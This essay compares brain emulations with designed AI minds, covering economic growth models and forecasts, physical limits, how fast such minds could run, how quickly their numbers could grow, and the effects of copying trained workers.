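g = (g_A + a·g_H − c·g_P) / (1 − β − c)

Here g_A, g_H and g_P are the yearly growth rates of general technology, the human population and computer prices. The output shares of human labour, computer labour (including ordinary computers) and all other capital are a, c and β.

The formula comes from adding up what each input contributes. Investors keep other capital in step with output, so it grows at g. They keep their spending on computers in step with output too, but prices fall, so the same money buys more machines each year and the number of machines grows at g − g_P. Multiplying each growth rate by the input's share gives

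g = g_A + a·g_H + β·g + c·(g − g_P)

and solving for g gives the formula. The denominator represents a feedback loop, in which extra output pays for more capital and computers, which produce more output.

In Hanson's example, the exponents on labour, other capital and ordinary computers are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, so g_P is about −35%. Before machines can replace people, the numerator is 0.0207 and the denominator is 0.48. Once they can, labour's 0.25 moves from a to c. The numerator rises fivefold to 0.1036 and the denominator roughly halves to 0.23, so growth is about ten times as fast.

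| Who does the work | a | c | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans do all the labour | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay exclusively human | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |

These are continuous rates. At 45%, output is 57% higher after a full year.

Most of the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If computers stopped getting cheaper on the day machines could do every job, g_P would be zero and growth would be 0.01/0.23, or 4.3%, no faster than before. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that being able to make workers as fast as needed could easily double or quadruple growth rates. But in the model with these numbers, if computer prices never fell, the switch to machine labour would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%.

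The derivation doesn't depend on the workers' motives, and it applies to both emulations and designed minds. The speed of growth, however, depends on how quickly each kind gets cheaper to run. At the hardware trend given earlier, a factor of 1.5 a year, an economy of emulations would grow at 52% a year and double in 16 months. If designed minds kept getting cheaper by a factor of four each year, the same formula would give a doubling time of five months. That is an upper estimate of the growth rate, since it assumes every computer in the economy benefits from better AI algorithms.

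None of these figures is very reliable. When Hanson raises the exponents by 20% and lowers technology growth to keep the starting rate the same, the new doubling time falls below six months. In another version, where technology and computers improve with experience, lowering the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 no steady rate exists because growth keeps accelerating. Hanson calls his main version conservative for this reason. A sceptic could reply that equations this sensitive can show which way growth would go, but not how fast.

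### The extrapolation from earlier eras

Hanson's other argument for fast growth extrapolates from past growth and needs no model of machines. According to figures in IEEE Spectrum, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming populations doubled every 900 years, and industrial output has been doubling about every 15 years. Growth in each new era was between 60 and 250 times as fast as in the one before. Hanson writes that if another era begins and follows this pattern, the economy will soon double every week to a month.

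The arithmetic does not quite match, since fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Hanson gets shorter times in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised May 2000) by fitting curves to two million years of estimated world output. In the version he prefers, industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, and the present economy grows more slowly because it is still partway through the change from farming. Dividing 6.3 years by the speedup factors seen in the past gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

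Hanson's paper on machine intelligence cites an earlier version of this projection, whose median prediction was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That would mean growth of 41% to 100% a year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year and takes over 20 years to double, so the median prediction was wrong about the date. But Hanson said at the time that the projection's uncertainties were large, and about half of events should happen later than their median forecast date, so one miss is only modest evidence against the method.

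In the model's preferred version, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, when the growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year. Actual growth has been not much more than half that, which suggests that the model was wrong about the present era as well as the next one.

Hanson's predicted dates have also changed a good deal. In June 1998 his post *Long-Run Growth Trends* predicted the change within about 50 years, with a new doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 revision gave several sample dates, including 1976, 1996 and 2072. In 2008 he wrote that by one comparison the change already seemed overdue and by another it would come around 2075. He tested the method by fitting the curves only to data up to 1900. One version then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the version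 he prefers predicted 22-fold and put the crossover to industry 40 years too late. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

Nobody can say much about the spread of possible outcomes, because there are only two past changes of era to learn from and the population figures for prehistory come partly from genetic evidence. The extrapolation also uses none of the five premises and would apply just as well to a world without digital minds, so it gives no reason to favour emulations or designed minds. Hanson brings in machines only when he asks what could cause such a change. Manufacturing makes up less than a tenth of the American economy, so even perfect factories would not be enough to cause it, whereas cheaper labour would affect nearly the whole economy.

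### How suddenly growth would speed up

Hanson compares his ranking of jobs by human advantage to a landscape that floods from the bottom up as machines get cheaper or better. If the ground slopes evenly, each rise in the water covers a few more jobs and growth speeds up gradually. But if much of the ground is a wide plateau, a small rise covers a vast number of jobs at once when the water reaches it.

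Hanson expects an emulation's abilities relative to a person's to be about the same in most tasks, so once it is cheaper than a human at one desk job, it is probably cheaper at most of them. On Overcoming Bias, he adds that emulation is all-or-nothing. Companies can sell a language model that does a third of a job, but a brain model missing a third of the brain may be worth nothing to an employer. So he expects emulations to displace most workers over a short period, and other software to displace them gradually.

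Even if emulations became able to do every job at once, they would take some years to replace human workers, because people earn different wages. Suppose emulations of equally good workers cost 100 dollars an hour when they first replace surgeons, and hardware gets cheaper by a factor of 1.5 a year. It would take nearly six years for emulations to fall to ten dollars an hour and replace the lowest-paid workers. They also couldn't take over manual jobs until there were good robot bodies. The change would therefore take a few years, which is still very fast compared with the Industrial Revolution.

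Designed minds take over tasks unevenly, but their effect on growth could still be sudden. In his Epoch AI interview, Trammell gives the example of a researcher who has to email him and then discuss the same points on a video call. A language model could write the email, but she would then have to study it to prepare for the call, so writing it herself is quicker. The model saves her no time until it can also handle the call, and then it can take over both tasks at once. If many jobs are like this, AI will affect growth later than a count of automated tasks suggests, and then more abruptly. That would weaken Hanson's contrast between the two kinds of mind, though an emulation could still do all of a job's tasks from the start.

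### The arguments that Erdil and Besiroglu weighed

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They call growth explosive if world output in some year is at least 30% above its previous peak. They were writing about designed minds, but most of their reasoning concerns the cost and number of workers.

Their first argument starts from an estimate, based on American data, that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. Suppose 1% more of everything that investment can buy, including machine workers, also raises output directly by more than 0.68%. The two effects then add up to more than 1%, so each round of investment yields a more than proportional return and growth accelerates. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so growth would accelerate even in his conservative model if research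 raised productivity at this rate. The argument also applies to emulated researchers.

The second argument needs no new technology, only cheap workers. If society invests a fraction s of its output, and a machine that replaces one worker costs no more than

s^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars

then output grows by more than 30% a year. At an investment rate of 20%, the limit is about 15,000 dollars. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at the same figure for the cost of a machine worker, by assuming that AI software can match the efficiency of the brain and that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. An emulation would need about 10¹⁹, by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate. At the same prices it would cost some 150 million dollars, and hardware improvements alone would take about 23 years to bring that down to 15,000. Here the conclusion depends on the kind of mind, at least for the next two decades.

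The third argument allows for a one-off jump in output. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks and do them almost without limit, while all the freed people and other resources move to the remaining 10%. If the tasks depend on each other moderately strongly, output rises 100-fold. Spread evenly over ten years, that is growth of 58% a year. Over 20 years it is 26% a year, just below the threshold.

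The table lists the nine objections and how likely the authors think each is to prevent explosive growth. They do not consider emulations separately, so the last column extends the comparison to them.

| Objection | Likelihood of blocking explosive growth | Does it apply equally to emulations? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Perhaps more at first, since scans and large computers are easy to police |
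| Scarce land, energy or other inputs | Unlikely | More, while each emulation needs so much computing |
| Slow automation of difficult tasks | Unlikely | Much less for mental work |
| AI that nobody can trust unsupervised | Unlikely | Probably less, since employers can get to know the original person |
| Research that is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Yes |
| Growth that official statistics miss | Unlikely | Yes |
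| Customers who prefer humans | Very unlikely | Perhaps less, if they accept a copied person |
| Earlier inventions that did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | Yes |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely | Yes |

Even if each of the nine obstacles is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, the chance that at least one of them does could be high. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections tend to be right or wrong together, since very capable machines would help to overcome several of the obstacles. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all jobs, and call estimates below 20% unreasonably low. They base much of this on growth theory, which they admit they are applying far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it.

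Their answer to the argument from earlier inventions matters most for Hanson's forecast. Computers and electricity did not raise long-run growth, but neither let investors buy more labour in general. An economy can reinvest its output in factories or power stations, but it cannot turn output into more adults within a few years. Both emulations and designed minds would remove this limit if they could do nearly every job, so the answer depends on the substitution premise.

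### Tasks that hold back the rest

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) shows how growth could stay modest even after machines have taken over most work. It builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries which become very productive often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming now needs few people and takes a small part of most budgets in rich countries, so even a much better tractor would add little to total output. Spending shifts to services that improve slowly. If tasks depend on each other in the same way, growth is limited by those that are essential and hard to improve.

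The same equations can also produce explosive growth. If machines do all research, and past ideas make new ones easier to find, output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy could produce infinite output, so some limit would have to slow growth first. Aghion and colleagues suggest three: tasks that machines cannot do, ideas that get harder to find, and natural laws. They point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and thermodynamics leaves them little room to improve further.

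William Nordhaus, another growth economist, argued that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. He devised several tests of whether the economy was approaching such a takeoff and concluded that it was not close.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the bottleneck. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

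(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output. If machines did half of all paid work, about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth at the authors' preferred σ of 0.3. At 0.75, it would more than triple.

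Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same mathematics but get far larger gains, mainly because they let workers and other resources move to the tasks that aren't automated. Jones and Tonetti's calculation leaves them where they are. If machines do 95% of tasks without limit and σ is 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold when nobody moves. If everything that automation frees moves into the last 5% of tasks, those tasks get 20 times the resources and output rises 72-fold. The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, since a redundant lawyer can learn to care for the elderly but may never be very good at it.

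Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, assuming that automation helps produce ideas that lead to more automation. In the main version of their historical scenario, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would explode, but not until around 2060. If 3% of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually fall to a low rate set by how fast people improve at those tasks.

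They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines mattered mainly because they kept taking over new tasks. But the researchers had no direct record of when machines took over each task, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for estimates, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what the tool reported, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the result loses most of its support.

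Emulations would remove the mental bottlenecks to growth almost by definition, but would leave the physical ones and those that customers insist on. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people will probably do for decades, such as negotiating a delicate deal, rewiring an old building, calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, and playing professional sport. An emulation could do the negotiating as soon as it was cheap enough. An emulated electrician would know what to do but would need a robot body with good hands. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that one essential physical task that machines can never do is enough to keep human labour necessary, however much computing there is. An emulated nurse would need a body too, and a patient who accepted it. Sport would stay human because spectators want to watch humans.

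The order of arrival matters because, when every task is essential, the last tasks to be automated hold back the most output. Designed minds may have taken over most mental work by the time anyone can emulate a brain. Emulations might then replace relatively few people and still speed up growth a great deal, because they would do the tasks other machines could not. They would add little if designed minds could already do all the essential mental work and only physical tasks still limited output.

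Emulations would do less than designed minds to overcome the difficulty of finding new ideas. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of this difficulty. The first is that researchers need ever more training to reach the frontier of their subjects. A designed mind that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might escape this problem. An emulated scientist would have a human capacity for learning, though its copies would not have to repeat the training. The second possible cause is that fewer ideas are left to find, which would be a problem for both kinds of mind.

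Large research teams present a similar difficulty. Trammell doubts that a sudden flood of researchers would speed up progress without limit, because people can't divide a large project efficiently when each understands only a small part of it. Designed minds might avoid this problem by growing until one mind can do the work of several researchers, but a large team of emulations would still have to coordinate its work.

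Further progress also depends on a growing supply of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares software improvements that reduce the computing each automated researcher needs to population growth in a human economy. Without these improvements, the number of automated researchers in its model stays fixed and research cannot keep accelerating. Designed minds have had such improvements every year, but emulations may have to rely on more and better hardware to increase their numbers.

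Economists who expect AI to be powerful still disagree about how long the bottlenecks will last. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that the large gains won't come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his point that the computing power on a desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that automation will come earlier than Jones expects, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on how AI affects research and innovation, cites another recent model in which growth can explode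 despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

These forecasts differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the last few tasks to be automated, and the growth data so far are not enough to tell which is right. The assumption that digital minds can do those tasks is easier to defend for emulations, but only because a working emulation can do them by definition.

### Physical limits

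Natural limits must stop growth eventually, so the question is how soon. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people use about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and have built on about 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use had to rise in proportion to output, output could grow about 67-fold before the land ran out. That would take 16 years at 30% growth a year, about nine years at Hanson's 18-month doubling time, and six months if output doubled every month.

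Land is therefore a weak objection to the result of Hanson's model but a much stronger one to his extrapolation. He suggested in IEEE Spectrum that after a change like the Industrial Revolution, output might grow a million-fold within two years of when it first doubles annually. The economy would have at most a thousand times as much solar energy, so each unit of output could use at most a thousandth as much as before. Better technology might achieve that, but it is unlikely to do so within two years.

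Construction and manufacturing capacity may limit growth before sunlight does. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years. Explosive growth would require about 30% a year, which they think is possible with machines helping to build more machines. But China was copying equipment that other countries had already developed, while the first digital economy would have to invent much of its own.

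These limits apply to both kinds of mind, but at different population sizes. If an emulation needed 10,000 times as much computing as a designed mind, emulations would use up the available energy with far fewer workers, unless their hardware became correspondingly more efficient.

### Slow adoption

A machine can also go unused for years after it becomes able to do a job. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy only as fast as people, firms and institutions can change, however quickly the models improve. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rearranged their buildings and ways of working around them. Rules and caution slow adoption further in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm.

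Some economic estimates of AI's effect on growth are also small. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports Daron Acemoglu's upper bound for AI's effect on American productivity, 0.66% in total over ten years, and his view that the true figure will be below 0.53%, because tasks without a clear measure of success are harder to automate. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035. But these estimates assume that AI will take over only a limited part of the economy, while Hanson's forecast is for an economy in which that limit no longer holds.

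Slow adoption may also hide growth at first. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on reorganising and official figures record the gains only later. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if machines take over tasks at a constant rate and each task is essential, growth is slow at first and very fast near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. They consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible transition, which would be slow enough to make the next two decades look normal but still fast by historical standards.

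A firm could employ an emulation without much of the reorganisation that a new kind of tool requires, because the emulation could read the same emails as its human colleagues, attend the same meetings by video and learn the firm's habits from them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the real constraint on growth is the cost of having people verify what machines produce. A firm might trust an emulated auditor to do this checking because of the original person's record, but it would have to test a designed mind first. Emulations would take longer to clear legal obstacles, since courts and licensing bodies would have to decide whether a copy of a qualified doctor is a qualified doctor.

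Competition would push institutions to move faster with both kinds of mind. If one hospital or country moves slowly, others can take its customers or outgrow it, and the incentive to keep up rises with the potential gains. But competition works less well when the slow institutions are regulators or courts that have no rivals.

Forecasts published since 2025 differ widely on how much growth to expect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years and then cause an industrial explosion. Its case rests on growth in research effort, which now rises by less than 5% a year worldwide, while the total mental work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Trammell thinks growth ten times as fast as today's is more likely than not within 50 years, but gives only even odds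 of growth much faster than that. He warns that official figures might not show it, because goods count for less as they become abundant and their prices fall. Measured growth could then depend on a few new products that are still hard to make, even after machines do all the work.

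## How fast and how numerous digital minds would be

In Hanson's growth model, a thousand minds that work at human speed add the same labour as one mind that works a thousand times faster. Hanson therefore calls it a myth that fast minds alone would make an economy grow much faster. Speed has more effect on where the minds must be located and whether people can keep up with them.

### What limits the speed of a mind

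A computer runs a brain model in small steps. If each step updates every neuron once and covers a millisecond of brain time, a computer that takes a millisecond per step runs the mind at human speed, and one that takes a microsecond runs it a thousand times faster. The steps have to happen in order because each one depends on the last, but engineers can divide the work within a step among many processors. If each processor handles a million neurons in turn, a thousand times as many processors could handle a thousand neurons each and finish the step about a thousand times sooner.

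This is why Hanson expects cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed. In *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he estimates that this holds up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and speeds above perhaps a billion times human speed are impossible at any price. *The Age of Em* assumes that cost probably also stays proportional to speed down to a millionth of human speed, though at some point slowing a mind further stops making it cheaper because the machine still has to store it.

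The estimate of a million has some basis in physics. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, and circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is at least a million times as fast. But a fast machine also has to be compact. A signal on a circuit board covers only about 15 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a mind could not run at a million times human speed on processors spread across a large building.

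Heat is a more immediate problem. Raising a processor's clock speed usually takes a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Adding processors instead keeps the energy per thought the same, but a mind that thinks a thousand times faster still needs a thousand times the power. The 12,500 H100 chips that would hold one emulation draw up to 700 watts each, or about 9 megawatts in all. At a thousand times human speed, similar hardware would draw 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Fast emulations therefore need far more efficient computers than today's.

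Hanson expects them to run on reversible hardware. By Landauer's principle, which Genewein and colleagues list among the physical limits on any AI, erasing information always costs some energy. Reversible hardware avoids most erasure, and it wastes less energy the more slowly each part works. But slow parts take longer over each operation, which raises the rent. If each part works at speed v, then

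cost per operation = h/v + e·v

where h reflects the rent for the hardware and e the price of energy and cooling. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which fits Hanson's forecast that emulations would spend about as much on renting hardware as on powering and cooling it. The cheapest fast mind would then consist of a great many slow parts. The formula applies to designed minds too, provided that engineers can divide their work as finely.

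### Signal delay and cities

To a mind that runs s times as fast as a human, a wait of t seconds feels like s × t seconds. A round trip of 0.1 seconds, about what a signal in optical fibre needs to get from London to Tokyo and back, feels like 100 seconds at a thousand times human speed. If people can converse naturally with a delay of up to r seconds, the greatest distance between two fast minds in conversation is

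d = c·r / 2s

where c is the speed of light. The table uses a value of 0.1 seconds for r.

| Speed relative to a human | Greatest distance for natural conversation | How long a 0.1-second round trip feels | How long an hour's drive feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 0.1 seconds | 1 hour |
| 10 | 1,500 km | 1 second | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 100 seconds | 6 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 28 hours | 114 years |

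Hanson gives the same figure of 15 kilometres for emulations running at a thousand times human speed, the speed he considers typical. He expects most emulations to live in a few tall, dense cities, with the faster ones mostly near the centre. Cooling pipes, perhaps carrying an ice slurry in and near-boiling water out, would fill about half of each city's volume. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that this concentration in cities would leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while.

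Fast digital minds that work together have a reason to live close together, whether they are emulated or designed. Suppose two language models each work for two seconds and then need a reply from the other before continuing. With a round trip of 0.1 seconds, they spend about 5% of their time waiting. If they worked a thousand times faster, they would finish each stretch in two milliseconds and spend 98% of their time waiting. Their owner could pause them during the wait, which would save computing and spare an emulation the boredom, but the joint work would not finish any sooner.

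The strength of this pull depends on how often the minds need to communicate. Emulations would probably talk back and forth as people do. Designed minds might send much longer messages less often, and while a model waits for a reply, the server can give its processors to another customer. Copying also weakens the case for a few huge cities, because an employer who needs a team on another continent can copy the whole team there and let it work independently. We can therefore expect fast minds that interact often to cluster, whether they are emulated or designed. Hanson's forecast of a few giant cities also depends on most work involving frequent contact with many other minds.

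The forecast that emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed is less secure. Much faster emulations could not talk naturally across a city, and Hanson thinks the jobs of much slower ones would change before their careers ended. If the economy doubles every month, a mind at 1,000 times human speed experiences 83 years between doublings. But if the economy doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, a mind at 55 times human speed experiences about the same. The argument about careers also depends on workers becoming set in their ways, as Hanson expects emulated brains to do within a few centuries of experience, whereas an employer might retrain a designed mind when the job changed.

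Hanson also expects emulations to cluster at standard speeds, each about eight times the one below, because minds that often talk to each other benefit from running at similar speeds. He thinks these clusters would become social classes. Faster emulations would have higher status, "at least by our status cues", because they would tend to be richer, win more arguments and hold the top jobs.

Designed minds are already sold at different speeds, but the faster ones don't outrank the slower ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a slower service at half the standard price and a faster one at double. The customer chooses a speed for each request, and a slow copy has no reason to defer to a fast one. Having to work together is enough to make minds cluster at a few speeds, but they would form a class system only if they cared about rank. A model trained on human writing might imitate such deference,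 but a forecaster would need separate evidence that it did.

### How fast designed minds are now

Suppliers measure the speed of language models in tokens per second. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises more than 50 tokens per second from GPT-5, a 2025 model, and more than 80 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. It also promises more than 80 from GPT-4.1, which is older than both, so ordinary service has not sped up the way prices have fallen.

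Special hardware has made a much larger difference. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on plate-sized chips from Cerebras. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) compares this with 68 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at standard speed. Six months later, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a mode for a small group of customers in which GPT-5.6 Sol produces up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times the standard speed.

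The price of speed is falling too. *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* (The Decoder, February) reported that Anthropic charged up to six times the standard rate for 2.5 times the speed. Later in the year, Anthropic charged twice the standard rate for the same gain on its newer models.

These prices are per token, but Hanson's rule concerns the cost per hour. A model in fast mode also produces 2.5 times as many tokens in an hour, so an hour of fast work cost up to 15 times as much as an hour at standard speed in February, and five times as much later. Under Hanson's rule it would cost 2.5 times as much. Prices include profit, so the true cost of speed may be closer to proportional than these figures suggest. But some of the premium has a technical cause. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory for each token, and serving many customers with each read lowers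 the cost per customer. Faster service usually means fewer customers at a time. Emulations could hardly share reads this way at any speed, because each copy's synapses would change as it learned. Their costs might therefore follow Hanson's rule more closely, though from a higher starting point.

Tokens per second are also a poor measure of how fast a mind thinks. At 750 tokens a second, a model writes more than 200 times as fast as a person talks. But it may need thousands of tokens for a problem that a person solves at a glance, and another model may need only a tenth as many. Faster writing also doesn't speed up every part of a job. Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that the mode mainly increases output per second and does less to shorten the wait for the first token. If a model spends ten minutes writing a program and ten minutes waiting for tests, writing 14 times faster cuts the job from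 20 minutes to just under 11.

The time to finish a whole job is a better guide. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments at night and look at the results in the morning, and the company expects its fastest service to allow several rounds in one working day. Some waits will not shrink, because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, experiments on living organisms, economies and other systems that nobody can simulate precisely enough have to run in real time. An eight-hour experiment would seem to take 11 months to either kind of mind running at a thousand times human speed.

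### From one mind to a million

If the computing power a mind needs is proportional to its speed, the same computers can run a million minds at human speed or a thousand minds at a thousand times human speed. A forecast of how many digital minds will exist therefore means little unless it also gives their speed.

Training a designed mind takes far more computing power than running one copy, so once training ends, the developer has enough hardware to run many copies. Suppose it trained the mind on a million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the mind also needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to run at human speed, which is one estimate for the human brain, those chips can run a million copies. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an emulation needs 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the same chips could run only about a hundred emulations.

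The argument from spare hardware is also weaker for emulations because much of the equipment for making an emulation is microscopes, which cannot run minds. If scanning turned out to be the last obstacle, cheap computers might be plentiful by the time someone overcame it, but designed minds would probably be using them, and the first emulation's owner would have to outbid the owners of the designed minds.

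Where empty machines exist, either kind of mind could fill them quickly. A designed mind that takes up a terabyte would cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 80 seconds. If every copy then sends out another, the population doubles every 80 seconds and passes a million in under half an hour. An emulation that takes up a petabyte would need 22 hours for each doubling and about 18 days to reach a million. Bostrom's forecast of a population that doubles in minutes fits a designed mind of this size better than an emulation, though faster links would narrow the gap.

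Once existing computers are running as many minds as they can, the population can grow only as fast as the supply of computing. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that people can keep building hardware quickly as long as the minds' output pays for it. Population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Better chips and algorithms also cut running costs about fourfold a year, so the number of copies that can run would grow roughly tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, ten billion copies could run for each one that can run today.

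At that rate, the number of designed minds of a given ability could double every three to four months. If emulations gained nothing from better algorithms, their number would double about every six months and grow roughly 550,000-fold in a decade. Both rates are extraordinary for a population, but much slower than doubling within days. For the population to keep doubling within days after the first rush, factories would also have to double their output of computers within days.

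The minds alive at any one time may also be a small fraction of all those that ever live. Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to delete obsolete minds often and immediately run the newest version on the same hardware, whereas a human replacement takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up.

### A survey of minds that can feel

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people how fast a population of digital minds would grow. They counted only minds capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to be benefited or harmed, which excludes software workers that feel nothing. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four people who claimed no specific expertise.

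The median estimates were a 73% chance that somebody will eventually create a digital mind, with 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants put the chance that brain simulations could in principle have experiences at 88%, against 70% for machine-learning systems. But they gave machine learning a 50% chance of producing the first digital mind and brain simulation only 15%, mainly because machine learning gets much more money and effort.

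For the question about growth, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and exist by 2040. They then estimated how many years all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans.

| Humans matched | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out those who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
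| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer. The medians imply a thousandfold rise in the second year, about tenfold a year for the next three years, and fourfold a year after that. We would expect growth to slow like this if the first minds filled spare hardware and later ones had to wait for new computers.

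Some participants reasoned from how much computing power would be available. In one calculation, each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a trillion minds would need 10²⁷, which might well be available when the first digital mind appears. A trillion emulations would need 10,000 times as much. Other participants thought there might be little demand for minds that feel, or that developers would stop once they realised what they had made.

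Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important. The assumption about 2040 also favours fast growth, because if such minds exist by then, they are probably easy to make. The estimates in the table measure capacity for welfare rather than the number of minds, so a single mind with an enormous capacity could match thousands of humans. The survey is evidence about only one kind of mind, because nobody estimated growth assuming that an emulation came first.

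### Events too fast for people

Hanson's forecast that humans could watch fast events but not take part in them depends only on how fast the minds run. While a person slept for eight hours, minds running at a thousand times human speed would have 11 months to argue, trade and change their plans. Today, a model that produces 750 tokens a second can already write about 34,000 words in a minute, which would take a person more than two hours to read. Even if those words don't amount to much as thought, nobody can supervise such a model by reading everything it writes.

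Caplan's reply, that chief executives take part without following the details, also applies to both kinds of mind. But a chief executive has to hear about a problem in time to act. During a ten-minute meeting, staff running at a thousand times human speed would have a week to make the problem worse. A manager could ask an emulation or a designed mind to slow down and explain itself, or pause the whole team until the meeting was over. Either would restore some control but delay the work.

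Whether important decisions would be made at machine speed depends mainly on who can wait for a human to make them. When a system fails at OpenAI, its fastest model helps find the cause, but engineers still decide what to do. If the model takes one minute and the engineer takes ten, a model 14 times as fast shortens the whole process by less than a minute. As models get faster, human decisions take up a larger share of the total time, and a firm gains more by removing the human. The forecast that decisions would move to machine speed depends on fast minds and competition, but it holds whether the minds are emulated or designed. It fails where an enforceable law makes every competitor wait for a human decision.

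Whether a mind is emulated or designed might still affect how soon people let it make decisions without them. A board that had worked with a manager for twenty years might let an emulation of that manager approve payments overnight, but insist on months of tests before letting a designed mind do the same. Such caution would hold up more work as the minds got faster, and a few years of good results from designed minds might end it. People would have much less trouble keeping up with farming or construction, where even very fast minds would have to wait for crops to grow and concrete to set.

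## What copying trained workers does to organisations

Firms today have to train each worker separately. Teaching a thousand surgeons takes roughly a thousand times as much effort as teaching one, and each surgeon's skill is lost when they retire. A hospital that could copy a digital surgeon would pay for the training only once. That would change how much training is worth buying, how many different minds an economy uses, and perhaps how large firms grow.

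### Why a few templates might do most of the work

Suppose a developer can train an ordinary digital accountant for 10 million dollars or a better one for 100 million. The table divides each cost by the number of copies in use.

| Copies in use | Training cost per copy, ordinary accountant | Training cost per copy, better accountant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
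| 1,000,000 | $10 | $100 |

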